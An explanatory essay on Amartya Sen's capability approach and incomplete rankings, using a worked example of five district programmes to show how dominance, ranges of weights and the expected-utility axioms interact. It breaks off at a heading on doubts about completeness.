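# Incomplete capability rankings and expected-utility maximization

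## Capabilities, orderings and expected utility

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture and developed it over the following decade, and the United Nations Development Programme has since used it as a broader alternative to measures such as income per head. Sen holds that these judgements often yield only a partial ranking, in which some policies are clearly better than others but certain pairs stay unranked even after careful thought. Expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes that every pair is ranked, so the two conflict when someone has to use a capability ranking with unranked pairs to choose under uncertainty.

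Suppose an official can fund one of five programmes for a district and has scored each for health and for schooling, where higher is better. Programme A scores 8 for health and 4 for schooling, written (8, 4). B is (5, 8), C is (4, 3), D is (9, 1) and E is (6, 6). The official thinks both health and schooling matter but has no exact rate for trading one against the other.

### Functionings and capability

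Sen's basic unit is the functioning, something a person manages to do or be, such as being healthy or being able to read. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings that the person could really achieve. Sen illustrates this with a bicycle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* recounts. A bicycle lets most people reach more places, but it doesn't do this for a person without legs, even if she finds it delightful. Counting her possessions or surveying her feelings would therefore miss that the bicycle gives her no transport.

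Capability also covers options that people leave unused. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, and so equal in that functioning, but the person who fasts could have eaten.

The bicycle example also illustrates Sen's objection to using income, or any other stock of resources, as the sole measure. People differ in how well they can turn the same resources into functionings: a pregnant woman needs more food to be equally well nourished, and a disabled person may need expensive equipment to travel the same distance. Two people with identical incomes can therefore have very different lives open to them. Sen raised this objection against the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice compares people by their share of "primary goods", the all-purpose means that anyone needs whatever their plans.

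Happiness fails for a different reason. Sen, in *The Standard of Living*, his Tanner Lectures of 1985, describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen thinks it absurd to conclude that this man's standard of living is high. He grants that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only valuable thing, and in his scheme being happy can count as one functioning among several. Sen also rejects the strength of people's desires as a general measure of value. He argues that we normally desire a thing because we value it, and that someone who said he valued a thing because he desired it would not have explained why he valued it.

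A ranking can be complete even when there are several things to value and somebody has to say how much each one counts. If the official gave health and schooling equal weight, the five programmes would have a complete ranking, with B at 6.5, A and E tied at 6, D at 5 and C at 3.5. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, his annual lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy, is impatient with people who confuse having several things to value with having gaps in a ranking. A person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, though no common unit measures both. Gaps appear when reasoning fails to settle the relative importance of the things valued. The official, who accepts any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.7, is in that position.

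### The vocabulary of ranking

The whole vocabulary is defined from one relation, "at least as good as". Any two options x and y fall into one of four cases, depending on whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x is better than y |
| No | Yes | y is better than x |
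| Yes | Yes | x and y are equally good |
| No | No | x and y are unranked |

A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. It is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, which rules out the last row of the table. A partial ordering is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

An incomplete ranking is easy to confuse with other ways in which a theory can be incomplete. Qizilbash, in *Utilitarianism and Some of Its Critics*, distinguishes three. A theory may cover only part of its subject, as Rawls's covers only the part of morality that concerns justice. It may be open-ended, so that different people can fill it in differently. Sen declines to fix a list of functionings partly for this reason, whereas the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the approach,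 does provide one. Or it may fail to yield a complete "at least as good as" relation, which Qizilbash calls evaluative incompleteness. Only this third kind conflicts with expected-utility theory.

### Why unranked differs from equally good

Programmes A and B are an example of the last row of the table. With a weight of 0.4 on health and 0.6 on schooling, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.8. With 0.7 on health and 0.3 on schooling, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.9. If the official follows what Sen calls the intersection approach, and ranks one programme above another only when all the acceptable weights agree, neither A nor B ranks above the other.

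The small-improvement test shows that A and B are not equally good. Let A+ be programme A with slightly more of both things, (8.2, 4.2). A+ is better than A on any view that values health and schooling at all. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, by the transitivity of "at least as good as". But with a weight of 0.4 on health, A+ scores 5.8 and B scores 6.8, so A+ is not better than B.

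Any small improvement to one of two equal options breaks the tie, but if the options are unranked, it may leave them unranked. In this example, A would need more than one point added to both its scores to overtake B on every acceptable weight.

*Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri 2013) gives an everyday example. A buyer cannot choose between a flat in New York and a flat in Boston. The buyer also cannot choose between the New York flat and a second flat in Boston. If being unable to choose between two flats meant finding them equally good, the buyer would have to find the two Boston flats equally good too, but the buyer may clearly prefer one of them.

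Their other case is less convincing. Somebody touches three cooking burners. The first feels the same as the second and the second the same as the third, but the third feels hotter than the first. Bellanca and Biggeri conclude that the middle burner is not comparable with the others. But temperatures form a complete order, so the likelier explanation is that touch cannot detect small differences. The case is a useful warning about the test itself, since a judge may fail to respond to a small improvement only because they cannot detect it.

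Difficulty in choosing between two options does not show that they are unranked either. Bellanca and Biggeri borrow an example from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, in which a mother can pay for music lessons for only one of her equally talented twin daughters. The two options are as equal as options can be, yet she finds a coin toss repugnant and wants a reason for her choice.

### Why Sen expects gaps

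In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen gave two reasons for accepting incomplete rankings. The fundamental reason is that well-being and inequality are partly indeterminate notions, so a ranking that placed every pair would be more precise than the notions themselves. Bellanca and Biggeri base this reason on the "ambiguities and shades of human judgments" about complex alternatives. The pragmatic reason is that even someone who hopes for a complete ranking one day can use the comparisons that are already settled without waiting for the rest.

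The abolition of slavery is Sen's best example of the pragmatic reason. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolition. Sen imagines that Smith would have left more room for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft would have liked, but they still agreed that a world without slavery was better than one with it. Economists still use the argument. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, start from Sen's case for partial orderings and are motivated by climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much weight to give inequality.

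If only the pragmatic reason for incompleteness holds, filling in a missing comparison correctly is progress, but if the fundamental reason holds, there is no correct comparison to fill in. In the 2016 lecture, Sen draws a closely related distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when more information or reflection might close the gap but the decision has to be taken now. Assertive incompleteness is a conclusion reached when reasoning has gone as far as it can.

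Sen illustrates assertive incompleteness with a man called Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Even after thinking as carefully as he can, Ashraf may find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed rather than the whole of Syria. Sen insists that Ashraf has left no question unanswered, because he answers "no" both when asked whether the first outcome is at least as good as the second and when asked the reverse. Anyone who says that one of the answers has to be "yes" must give a reason, and Sen adds that it begs the question to reply that a "yes" would make the decision easier.

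Ashraf's case is extreme, and readers who feel certain that a thousand lives outweigh any city will not share the gap in his ranking. The point still applies to them if their own reasoning cannot rank some other pair of options.

Sen had already discussed choice with an incomplete ranking in *Incompleteness and reasoned choice* (2004), which philosophers have read as denying that such gaps are a serious problem for practical reason. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) examines how gaps arise as a normal part of rational reflection, and what they imply for prudent decisions, ethics and theories of justice. He also uses a condition weaker than transitivity, taken from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Under transitivity, a person who judges x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, must judge x at least as good as z. Under Suzumura consistency, the person must not judge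 z better than x, but may leave the pair unranked. If the ranking is complete, the person must rank the pair, so x must be at least as good as z and the two requirements coincide. A person who reasons piecemeal can therefore be consistent before drawing every conclusion that transitivity requires.

### What an unranked pair might be

Philosophers disagree about how A and B are related when neither seems better and they fail the small-improvement test for equality. Sen's assertive incompleteness is one account of such cases.

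One answer is that there may be a single correct weight on health that the official does not know. If the weight is above 4/7 (about 0.57), A is better than B, and if it is below, B is better. Improving A to A+ lowers this threshold only to about 0.54, so the official, who is unsure of the weight over a much wider range, remains unsure which option is better. The small-improvement test detects this same pattern, so it shows that the official does not judge A and B equally good, but it cannot rule out a complete ranking that the official does not know. An official who accepts this account can put probabilities on the possible weights and average over them, and the gap is then in the official's knowledge rather than in the values. But the official must also accept that there is an exact true rate of exchange between health and schooling, which nobody could discover. Sen's fundamental reason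 for incompleteness is that such a rate need not exist.

The philosopher John Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. On his view, "A is better than B" can be neither true nor false, like "this man is bald" said of a man with thinning hair. He also claims that, at least in some domains, no items are incommensurate. Qizilbash (2012), in *Incommensurability or Vagueness?*, defines items as incommensurate when it is false that either is better than the other and false that they are equally good. Ashraf's two "no" answers make his outcomes incommensurate in this sense, so Broome and Sen disagree.

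Broome argues roughly as follows. If we improve A by tiny steps, it is at first false that the improved A is better than B, and eventually true. Nobody believes that one tiny step takes us from false to true, so there must be a stretch in between where it is vague whether the improved A is better. If there were also a zone where the two are incommensurate, then at its upper edge it would be false that B is better but no longer quite false that the improved A is better. Broome holds that whenever it is false that one option is better and not quite false that the other is, the other simply is better. The zone would then have a sharp edge, which nobody believes. He concludes that there is no incommensurate zone.

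The dispute between the two camps depends on the tipping principle. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects it, and Qizilbash (2014), in *'Incommensurability' and Vagueness*, calls it controversial. Without it, a zone of false comparisons can have vague borders, and both camps can be partly right. That seems the natural reading of the official's case. It would be hard to defend 0.4 and 0.7 as exact limits on the reasonable weights, and the limits of the gap between A and B are equally rough. A vagueness theorist could accept Sen's fundamental reason of 1992, which refers to indeterminate ideas, but the 2016 lecture goes beyond vagueness because Ashraf's noes are definite.

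The philosopher Ruth Chang adds a fourth relation, parity, to the usual three of better, worse and equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive value relation holds, so two items on a par count as comparable because parity is a positive relation. Chang's main argument proceeds by small steps. If B is made so poor that A is clearly better, the pair is comparable. B is then restored a little at a time. She argues that a tiny change in one respect can hardly turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the restored B is still comparable with A. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, some fourth relation must hold. The weak point is the premise about tiny changes, which has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.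 Philosophers who explain these cases by vagueness therefore have good reason to attack that premise.

The difference between parity and incomparability matters little to an official who has to use the ranking, because in both cases neither option is at least as good as the other. Ignorance matters far more, because only in that case is there a complete ranking that the official is unsure of.

### The expected-utility maximizer

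An expected-utility maximizer gives every possible outcome one number, its utility. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. This probability-weighted average is the action's expected utility, and the maximizer picks the action with the highest one. With the equal weights from before, a project with an even chance of turning out like B (6.5) or like C (3.5) has an expected utility of 5, so the maximizer prefers E, which is worth 6 for certain.

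The word "utility" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. In the utilitarian tradition it means something valuable in itself, such as pleasure. In modern choice theory it is a number that represents a ranking, with higher numbers for better options, whatever the ranking is based on. Sen shows that the two can disagree, using the example of a person whose tastes stay fixed while her capacity for enjoyment declines. Suppose a large bundle of goods would give her 10 units of pleasure in the first year and 5 in the second, while a small bundle would give her 8 and then 3. She has the small bundle in the first year and the large one in the second. Since she ranks the large bundle higher in both years, she is better off in the second year by a number that only represents her ranking, but her pleasure has fallen from 8 to 5.

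Expected-utility theory needs only the second meaning, with the addition that the distances between the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. For a choice between certain outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do. At equal weights, D for certain is worth 5, the same as the even gamble between B and C. Squaring all the utilities leaves the order of the three outcomes unchanged, but D is now worth 25 and the gamble 27.25. In the official's example, the weighted scores are utilities in this stronger sense for each acceptable weight on health, so averaging them is legitimate.

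Sen's case against happiness as the sole measure is therefore not an objection to expected-utility maximization. The theory does not require utilities to stand for happiness or income, and they could equally stand for a ranking of capabilities. The problem is that each outcome gets a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If A's number is larger than B's, the maximizer treats A as better, and if it is smaller, the maximizer treats B as better. If the numbers are equal, A+ comes out better than B, because its number must be higher than A's. None of these three results agrees with the official's ranking.

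Sen allows choice by expected values where the probabilities are reliable and "if we accept the foundational axioms" behind the method. Completeness is ordinarily one of these axioms, and the official's ranking violates it. Can an expected-utility maximizer use an incomplete ranking?

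## Building a ranking from dominance and a range of weights

The trouble the gaps cause depends on how many there are and which options they leave unranked, so the official has to build the ranking before testing it. Sen's Tanner Lectures set out a way to do this. The official decides which things are valuable and ranks whatever dominance alone can rank. The official then chooses a range of admissible weights and applies the intersection approach, keeping only the comparisons that all the weights support.

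### Choosing the valued things

Sen separates the question of which things are valuable from the question of how valuable each one is. Answering the first already yields a partial ranking. Calling health and schooling valuable means giving each a positive weight, without saying what the weights are. A programme with more health than another and no less schooling ranks higher at any positive weights, a relation called dominance. In the example, A, B and E all score higher than C (4, 3) on both, so dominance ranks three of the ten pairs. In each of the other seven, one programme leads on health and the other on schooling. D has the highest health score but is unranked against C, because it has one point of schooling to C's three.

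Sen expects dominance to do better where differences are large, as between the very rich and the very poor, or between two dates if a country has improved in every respect from one to the other.

The result depends heavily on the list of valued things. In Sen's mid-1980s comparison of China and India, life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and literacy was above two-thirds in China and about one-third in India. China dominates on those two functionings. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and Sen also counted its citizens' poor access to news against it. If the list also includes famine avoidance and access to news, neither country dominates the other.

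Adding functionings to the list can remove a dominance comparison between two options, but it can't create one unless the options were equal on every functioning already listed. Anyone who dislikes a comparison can therefore block it by finding one more functioning on which the losing option does better. Sen accepts that choosing what goes on the list is itself a value judgement. Anyone could subdivide a person's activities forever, and most of the resulting items don't matter in themselves.

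Dominance also works only when more of each thing is always better. In *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu imagine a case where this fails, in which eating more calories is good for a person up to 2,500 and bad beyond that. Sen's remedy is to look at what the calories are meant to achieve. He suspects that most such mixed cases involve means, and being well nourished, unlike eating, never becomes harmful as it increases. Something that is always bad, such as illness, is easier to handle, because the official can count a reduction as a gain.

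### Ratios and shares

To rank any of the remaining seven pairs, the official needs some view of how much health matters relative to schooling. Sen thinks it overambitious to ask for exact weights and recommends ranges, possibly wide ones. In *Inequality Reexamined*, in a passage that Bellanca and Biggeri quote, he supposes that people disagree about whether the weight on one thing, x, relative to another, y, should be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. They still agree that it lies between 1/5 and 1/2. Sen points out that this is enough to rank one unit of x and two of y above two units of x and one of y, although neither bundle dominates the other.

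These numbers could be ratios or shares. A ratio of 1/2 means that a unit of x counts half as much as a unit of y, whereas a share of 1/2 means that x gets half of the total weight, so the two count equally. If Sen means ratios, then at 1/2 the first bundle is worth 2.5 units of y and the second is worth 2, and the first is also worth more at the other three weights. If he means shares, both bundles are worth 1.5 at 1/2, so someone with that weight would call them equally good. Since Sen describes the first bundle as clearly better, he almost certainly means ratios. Written as shares, his four weights are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6.

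The first bundle ranks higher on either reading, because tying at one weight and leading at all the others is enough to rank higher. In the official's case, however, confusing shares with ratios would change the result. The official's 0.4 and 0.7 are shares, which correspond to health-to-schooling ratios of 2/3 and 7/3. A colleague who took 0.4 and 0.7 for ratios would be using shares between about 0.29 and 0.41. Those shares give a complete ranking of the five programmes, with B first, then E, A, D and C, but the official's own weights do not.

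A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale it applies to. If the official doubled every schooling score by marking out of twenty rather than ten, the official would have to halve the weight on schooling to keep the same ranking. People who argue about weights without first agreeing on the scales may have no real disagreement, or may overlook a real one.

### What every admissible weight supports

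If health gets a share w of the weight, a programme's score is w times its health score plus (1 − w) times its schooling score. A scores 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w, and B scores 5w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 3w. A's lead over B is therefore 7w − 4, which is zero when w is 4/7. Their ranking reverses at this value, called the pair's switching weight.

The official only has to check the two end weights, 0.4 and 0.7. The lead for each pair, such as 7w − 4, plots as a straight line, and a straight line that is above zero at both ends of a range is also above zero in between.

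| Pair | First programme's lead at w = 0.4 | First programme's lead at w = 0.7 | Switching weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.2 | 0.9 | 4/7 (0.57) | unranked |
| A and C | 2.2 | 3.1 | none | A better |
| A and D | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3/4 (0.75) | A better |
| A and E | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2 (0.50) | unranked |
| B and C | 3.4 | 2.2 | none | B better |
| B and D | 2.6 | −0.7 | 7/11 (0.64) | unranked |
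| B and E | 0.8 | −0.1 | 2/3 (0.67) | unranked |
| C and D | −0.8 | −2.9 | 2/7 (0.29) | D better |
| C and E | −2.6 | −2.3 | none | E better |
| D and E | −1.8 | 0.6 | 5/8 (0.63) | unranked |

The official's weight range adds two comparisons to the three from dominance, ranking A above D and D above C. Five of the ten pairs are now ranked. Dominance is the same test with the range widened to every weight between 0 and 1, so it ranks only the three pairs with no switching weight. The official's narrower range also ranks the two pairs whose switching weights fall outside it.

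With three or more valued things, the admissible weights form a region instead of a line segment. If each weight is limited only by an upper and a lower bound, the region has straight edges, and the official only needs to check its corners.

Adding up weighted scores assumes that each functioning has value without the others. This assumption fails in Bellanca and Biggeri's version of the fable of Buridan's ass. An exhausted donkey stands between oats and water, too weak to reach both, and will die if it has only one. Its weighted score would still rise if it reached the oats. Where two functionings are worthless apart, the official should treat them as a single functioning (here, getting both food and water) before assigning weights.

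The official still knows something about the five unranked pairs. B is four points higher than A in schooling and three points lower in health, and people in the district may want to know that even if nobody can say whether B is better overall. Sen says of the pairs a ranking leaves out that "there is no great failure in the inability to babble". He regards the separate functionings as the primary view of a person's standard of living and the overall ranking as secondary.

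### Narrowing the range

Suppose further discussion persuades the official that the weight on health lies between 0.6 and 0.65. A now scores between 6.4 and 6.6. B falls from 6.2 to 6.05 as the weight on health rises, D climbs from 5.8 to 6.2, E stays at 6 and C never gets above 3.65. A is better than every other programme at every weight in this range, so it is the best option. B is now also better than E, and the ranking covers eight pairs. B and D remain unranked against each other, as do D and E, because their switching weights of 0.636 and 0.625 still fall inside the range. These gaps don't affect the choice, because B, D and E are all worse than A.

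Bellanca and Biggeri report a stronger claim from Sen's earlier work, that the ranking usually becomes complete well before the weights become exact. The example illustrates this. There are no switching weights between 0.58 and 0.62, so any weight in that range gives the order A, B, E, D, C. If an official were sure the weight was in that range, a more precise figure would not change the ranking.

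Narrowing the range of weights helps only if it removes a switching weight. The official could narrow the range to 0.57–0.575 and A and B would still be unranked, because that range contains 4/7, whereas a much wider range that excluded 4/7 would rank them. An official with limited time should therefore begin by asking people about the switching weights. Asking whether a point of health is worth more than 4/3 of a point of schooling, which is the ratio at 4/7, would settle A against B more directly than asking for everybody's exact weights.

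### Who sets the weights

Sen's lectures give two sources for the weights. In self-evaluation, a person judges her own standard of living against other people's by her own values. In standard-evaluation, the weights come from values that the society commonly accepts. Sen does not call either better in general, because they answer different questions. He sees no paradox in a man thinking that he lives better than his neighbour while ranking lower by their society's standards.

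Standard-evaluation is well suited to the study of poverty. Sen's example is *Poor Britain* (1985), in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used a questionnaire to ask people what nobody should have to go without. The answers were fairly uniform. By the standard they implied, about five million adults and two and a half million children in Britain fell below the minimum, roughly a seventh of the population. Sen stresses that the researchers' own values need not enter into this, because what people in a society think necessary is a fact that a social scientist can find out.

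The official is spending public money on a whole district, so one resident's self-evaluation isn't enough. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen lets individuals choose weights by their own reasoning, but in *Development as Freedom* (1999) he requires public discussion and democratic acceptance for shared weights. Discussion can narrow the range of weights when someone gives up one they cannot defend, or widen it when someone raises a reasonable view that nobody had considered.

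Admitting another weight can remove comparisons from the ranking but never add any. If a resident convinced the others that 0.8 on health was also reasonable, D would score 7.4 at that weight and A would score 7.2, so the official could no longer rank A over D. A good case for 0.2 would remove the ranking of D over C. Whoever decides which weights are reasonable therefore also decides how complete the ranking will be, and an official who wants a clear answer has a motive to dismiss views that would remove comparisons. This is a good reason for debating the weights in public. A vote also cannot be the whole procedure, since a majority could get a complete ranking just by excluding the minority's weights.

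### Ranking sets of options

The example gives each programme a single pair of scores, as if the programme determined what people in the district would achieve. A capability, however, is a set of combinations that a person could achieve. Sen thinks judging living standards by what people achieve is largely but not entirely right. He imagines someone who can choose among four styles of life, chooses one, and then loses access to the other three. She still lives as she chose, but Sen finds it reasonable to say that her standard of living has fallen a little.

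Sen gives a simple rule for comparing such sets. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then a person who can choose between x and z is better placed than one who can choose between y and z. In the example, A is better than D and D is better than C, so {A, C} is better than {D, C}. Counting the options would be a poor way of valuing these sets, because each contains two and counting ignores how good they are.

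A more general rule values each set by its best element. Every finite set has a best element under a complete ranking, but {A, B} has none, because neither programme is at least as good as the other. The official could try to solve this by giving each set, at each admissible weight, the score of whichever member is ahead, and then keeping only the comparisons that hold at every weight.

As a result, the official ranks {A, B} above {E}, the set that contains only E, even though neither A nor B ranks above E on its own. E scores 6 at every weight. A beats E when the weight on health is above 0.5, and B beats E when it is below 2/3, so at least one of them beats E at every admissible weight. The score of {A, B} is lowest when the weight on health is 4/7, where it is about 6.29.

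Whether it makes sense to rank the set containing A and B above E depends on why A and B are unranked. If there is a true weight and the person will learn it before choosing, having both options is valuable because she can then pick the better one. If the incompleteness is assertive, there is no true weight to learn. She will end up with A or B, neither of which is better than E, so if she still ranks the set above E, she must value having the choice.

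Checking only the end weights also fails for sets. Suppose a sixth programme scored 6.4 on both health and schooling, and so 6.4 at every weight. The set {A, B} is ahead at weights of 0.4 and 0.7, where it scores 6.8, but behind at 4/7, where it scores 6.29. A set's score follows a bent line because its leading member changes partway along, so the official also has to check the weights where the line bends.

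Valuing a set by its highest-scoring member also misses what is lost when C is taken away in Sen's example of the four lives. C never scores higher than A, so {A, C} and {A} score the same at every weight. Sen suggests describing the functionings more fully, so that choosing A when C was available counts as a different achievement from having A with no alternative, much as fasting differs from starving. This describes the loss well, but it adds freedom of choice to the list of valued things, and people then have to agree on a weight for it too.

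### When people have different priorities

So far the official has applied one range of weights to everybody. Many people would also want the ranking to respect each person's own priorities where dominance doesn't settle the comparison. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, showed that it is very hard to combine dominance with this kind of respect. Under their principle of weak dominance, a person who has more of some functioning than another, and no less of any, has at least as high a standard of living, whoever the two people are. Minimal relativism requires some respect for differences between individuals' evaluations, or between the norms of different communities.

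The clash appears if the scores describe two people's lives. Maria puts a weight of 0.7 on health and Tom puts 0.4. B+ is B with 0.2 added to both scores, (5.2, 8.2), just as A+ is for A.

1. Maria is better off with A than with B+, because at her weight A scores 6.8 and B+ scores 6.1.
2. Maria with B+ is at least as well off as Tom with B, by dominance.
3. Tom is better off with B than with A+, because at his weight B scores 6.8 and A+ scores 5.8.
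4. Tom with A+ is at least as well off as Maria with A, by dominance.

Together, the four steps imply that Maria with A is better off than Maria with A, which is a contradiction. The first and third steps follow each person's own priorities, and the second and fourth use only dominance.

The general proof works the same way. It requires the ranking to be transitive and continuous. Continuity here means that a strict preference remains after any small enough change in the scores, so Maria still prefers A after B has improved slightly. A ranking on which even the smallest gain in health outweighed any loss of schooling would not be continuous, but few people would accept it.

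Allowing gaps in the ranking doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the proof never assumes completeness. In *Liberal Resourcism*, the economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne also weaken transitivity to a condition that matches Suzumura consistency, under which the first and last items in a chain may be unranked relative to each other. They still derive a contradiction, even when they apply dominance only where one person has more of everything than another.

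Pattanaik and Xu's 2008 paper finds the same structure in ordinary choices. It borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare about a buyer who prefers any car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When comfort and style conflict, the buyer gives more weight to comfort if both cars are Mercedes and more to style if both are Bentleys. These preferences seem sensible but cannot be both transitive and continuous.

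The paper also has a shorter proof for cases in which a person's identity matters even when the functionings are the same. Suppose that Maria with A counts as better off than Tom with A. By continuity, she would still be better off if her scores were very slightly lower. But Tom would then have higher scores than she did, so by dominance he would be at least as well off, which is a contradiction. This proof doesn't require transitivity.

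These conditions can't all hold, and Tungodden and Vallentyne think we should reject dominance between people with different priorities. In their example, one person cares almost only for apples and has 100 oranges and one apple, while another cares almost only for oranges and has 99 oranges and no apples. Dominance implies that the first person is better off, although she has hardly any of what she wants.

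The example is persuasive about fruit but weaker when applied to functionings. Someone who has been taught to expect nothing from school may put almost no weight on schooling. Deprivation can produce such attitudes, as Sen's contented but exploited worker illustrates. It is far from obvious that a person with this attitude should count as worse off than a neighbour who has less health and less schooling than she does. Dominance is easier to defend the more confident we are that everybody has reason to value the things on the list.

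### The indexing problem

Rawls's theory has a related difficulty, because an index of primary goods generally conflicts with the Pareto principle, which counts any change that everybody prefers as an improvement. Sen blamed the conflict partly on the index ignoring how citizens themselves rank the bundles, and he proposed the intersection approach instead. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, argue that this approach doesn't solve the problem. Their earlier discussion paper, *The indexing impasse* (1998), states the one exception, a society whose members all have the same preferences.

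Suppose that in one state of affairs Maria has A and Tom has B, and in another Maria has B+ and Tom has A+. Both prefer the first state, by 6.8 to 6.1 for her and 6.8 to 5.8 for him, so by the Pareto principle the first state is better. Now suppose that the official looks only at which bundles people hold and not at who holds them. The second state replaces A with A+ and B with B+, and both changes are improvements at every weight. The official therefore ranks the second state higher, which conflicts with the Pareto principle. Narrowing the range of weights does not remove the conflict, because dominance alone produces it. If Maria and Tom had the same weight, they could not both prefer the first state, and the conflict would disappear.

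Sen's distinction between self-evaluation and standard-evaluation offers an answer. The official can use Maria's weight to judge what is better for her by her own standards, and the publicly agreed range to compare her life with Tom's by shared standards. The contradiction arises only when someone combines the two kinds of comparison in one chain, so an official who always uses the public range will avoid it.

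That answer can lead to paternalism. Sen is willing to reject the Pareto principle, and he denies that doing so must be paternalistic, since people's utilities can differ from their considered judgements of their own lives. But he also says that paternalism, when it arises, consists in rejecting a person's self-evaluation. If 0.7 is Maria's considered weight, an official who moves her from A to B+ and calls it an improvement is rejecting her self-evaluation, and is therefore paternalistic in Sen's sense.

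In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2007) argues that there is a third option besides welfarism, which judges states of affairs by people's utilities, and perfectionism, which imposes one view of the good life on everyone. He finds it in the branch of social choice theory that deals with fairness, and argues that it can partly salvage the idea that having more of everything makes a person better off.

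A simple measure in the same spirit shows what "partly" might mean. The official could ask each person which balanced life, with equal scores for health and schooling, she would find as good as her own, and then compare people by those balanced lives. Maria with A and Tom with B would both name (6.8, 6.8). Maria with B+ would name (6.1, 6.1), so she would count as worse off than Tom with B although she has more of both things. Dominance would fail here, but it would still hold between people with the same priorities and between people whose lives are already balanced. The measure would also rank the first state higher, as Maria and Tom do.

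The official could instead ask about lives with twice as much health as schooling, rather than balanced ones. Maria with A would then name (8, 4), which is A itself, and Tom with B would name roughly (9.7, 4.9). Tom would now be ahead, although the two were level under the balanced yardstick.

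## Checking the ranking against the axioms of expected utility

So far the official has compared the programmes as if each were certain to deliver its scores. But programmes can fail, so the official also needs to rank lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. To extend the intersection approach to lotteries, the official ranks one at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected score at every admissible weight, from 0.4 to 0.7. Whether an expected-utility maximizer could use this ranking depends on which of the theory's axioms it satisfies.

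### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented expected-utility theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and they added its central theorem in an appendix to the second edition three years later. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state the modern version, in which a ranking of lotteries has to satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity mean the same for lotteries as for programmes. The other two, for any lotteries p, q and r, are:

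- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when some chance of p, with r otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of q, with r otherwise. This holds for every chance above zero.
- Continuity: if one series of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first series is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

A ranking satisfies all four exactly when there is a single utility function whose expected values put the lotteries in the same order.

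If the official were sure that the weight on health is 0.5, the axioms would yield a single utility function. A would then be worth 6, D 5 and C 3.5. A gamble between A and C is better than D if A is certain and worse if C is certain. By completeness, the official can compare D with every gamble in between, and by continuity, one of these gambles is exactly as good as D. Here that gamble gives a 60% chance of A, so D has a utility of 0.6 if C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1. By independence, the official can replace D with this gamble inside any larger lottery and get an equally good lottery. Doing this for every outcome turns each lottery into a simple gamble between A and C, whose chance of A is the lottery's expected utility. By transitivity, the original lotteries have the same order as these simple gambles.

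With the official's actual range of weights, this procedure gives D a range of utilities instead of a single number. D is better than the gamble if the chance of A is 4/11 (about 36%) or less, and worse if it is 29/31 (about 94%) or more. In between, the two are unranked. The lower figure is D's utility when the weight on health is 0.4, and the higher figure is its utility when the weight is 0.7.

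Ranking by expected score at any one weight satisfies all four axioms. When the official requires a comparison to hold at every weight, the ranking still satisfies transitivity, independence and continuity. It is incomplete because A has a higher expected score than B at some weights and a lower one at others.

Independence concerns chances, and it would be a poor axiom for physical mixtures. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's tastes satisfy it for different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Ingredients in a cup affect each other, but only one outcome of a lottery happens. If A is better than D, it is hard to see why the possibility of getting C instead should reverse that. Still, many people's choices violate independence in some experiments, and theorists have disputed it more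 than any other axiom.

The official could keep completeness and give up another axiom. Without transitivity, the official could call every unranked pair equally good. One lottery would then be at least as good as another if it scored at least as high at some admissible weight, rather than at all of them. Hara and colleagues analyse rankings of this kind. A would be at least as good as B (at 0.7) and B at least as good as A+ (at 0.4), although A+ is better than A. An official who ranked by expected health first and used schooling only to break ties would keep completeness and transitivity but violate continuity. Hausner and Wendel showed in 1952 that such rankings need an ordered list of utilities, where a later one counts only if the earlier ones tie. Neither option suits the official, who thinks that A+ improves on A and that a large enough gain in schooling can outweigh a loss of health.

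### Doubts about completeness

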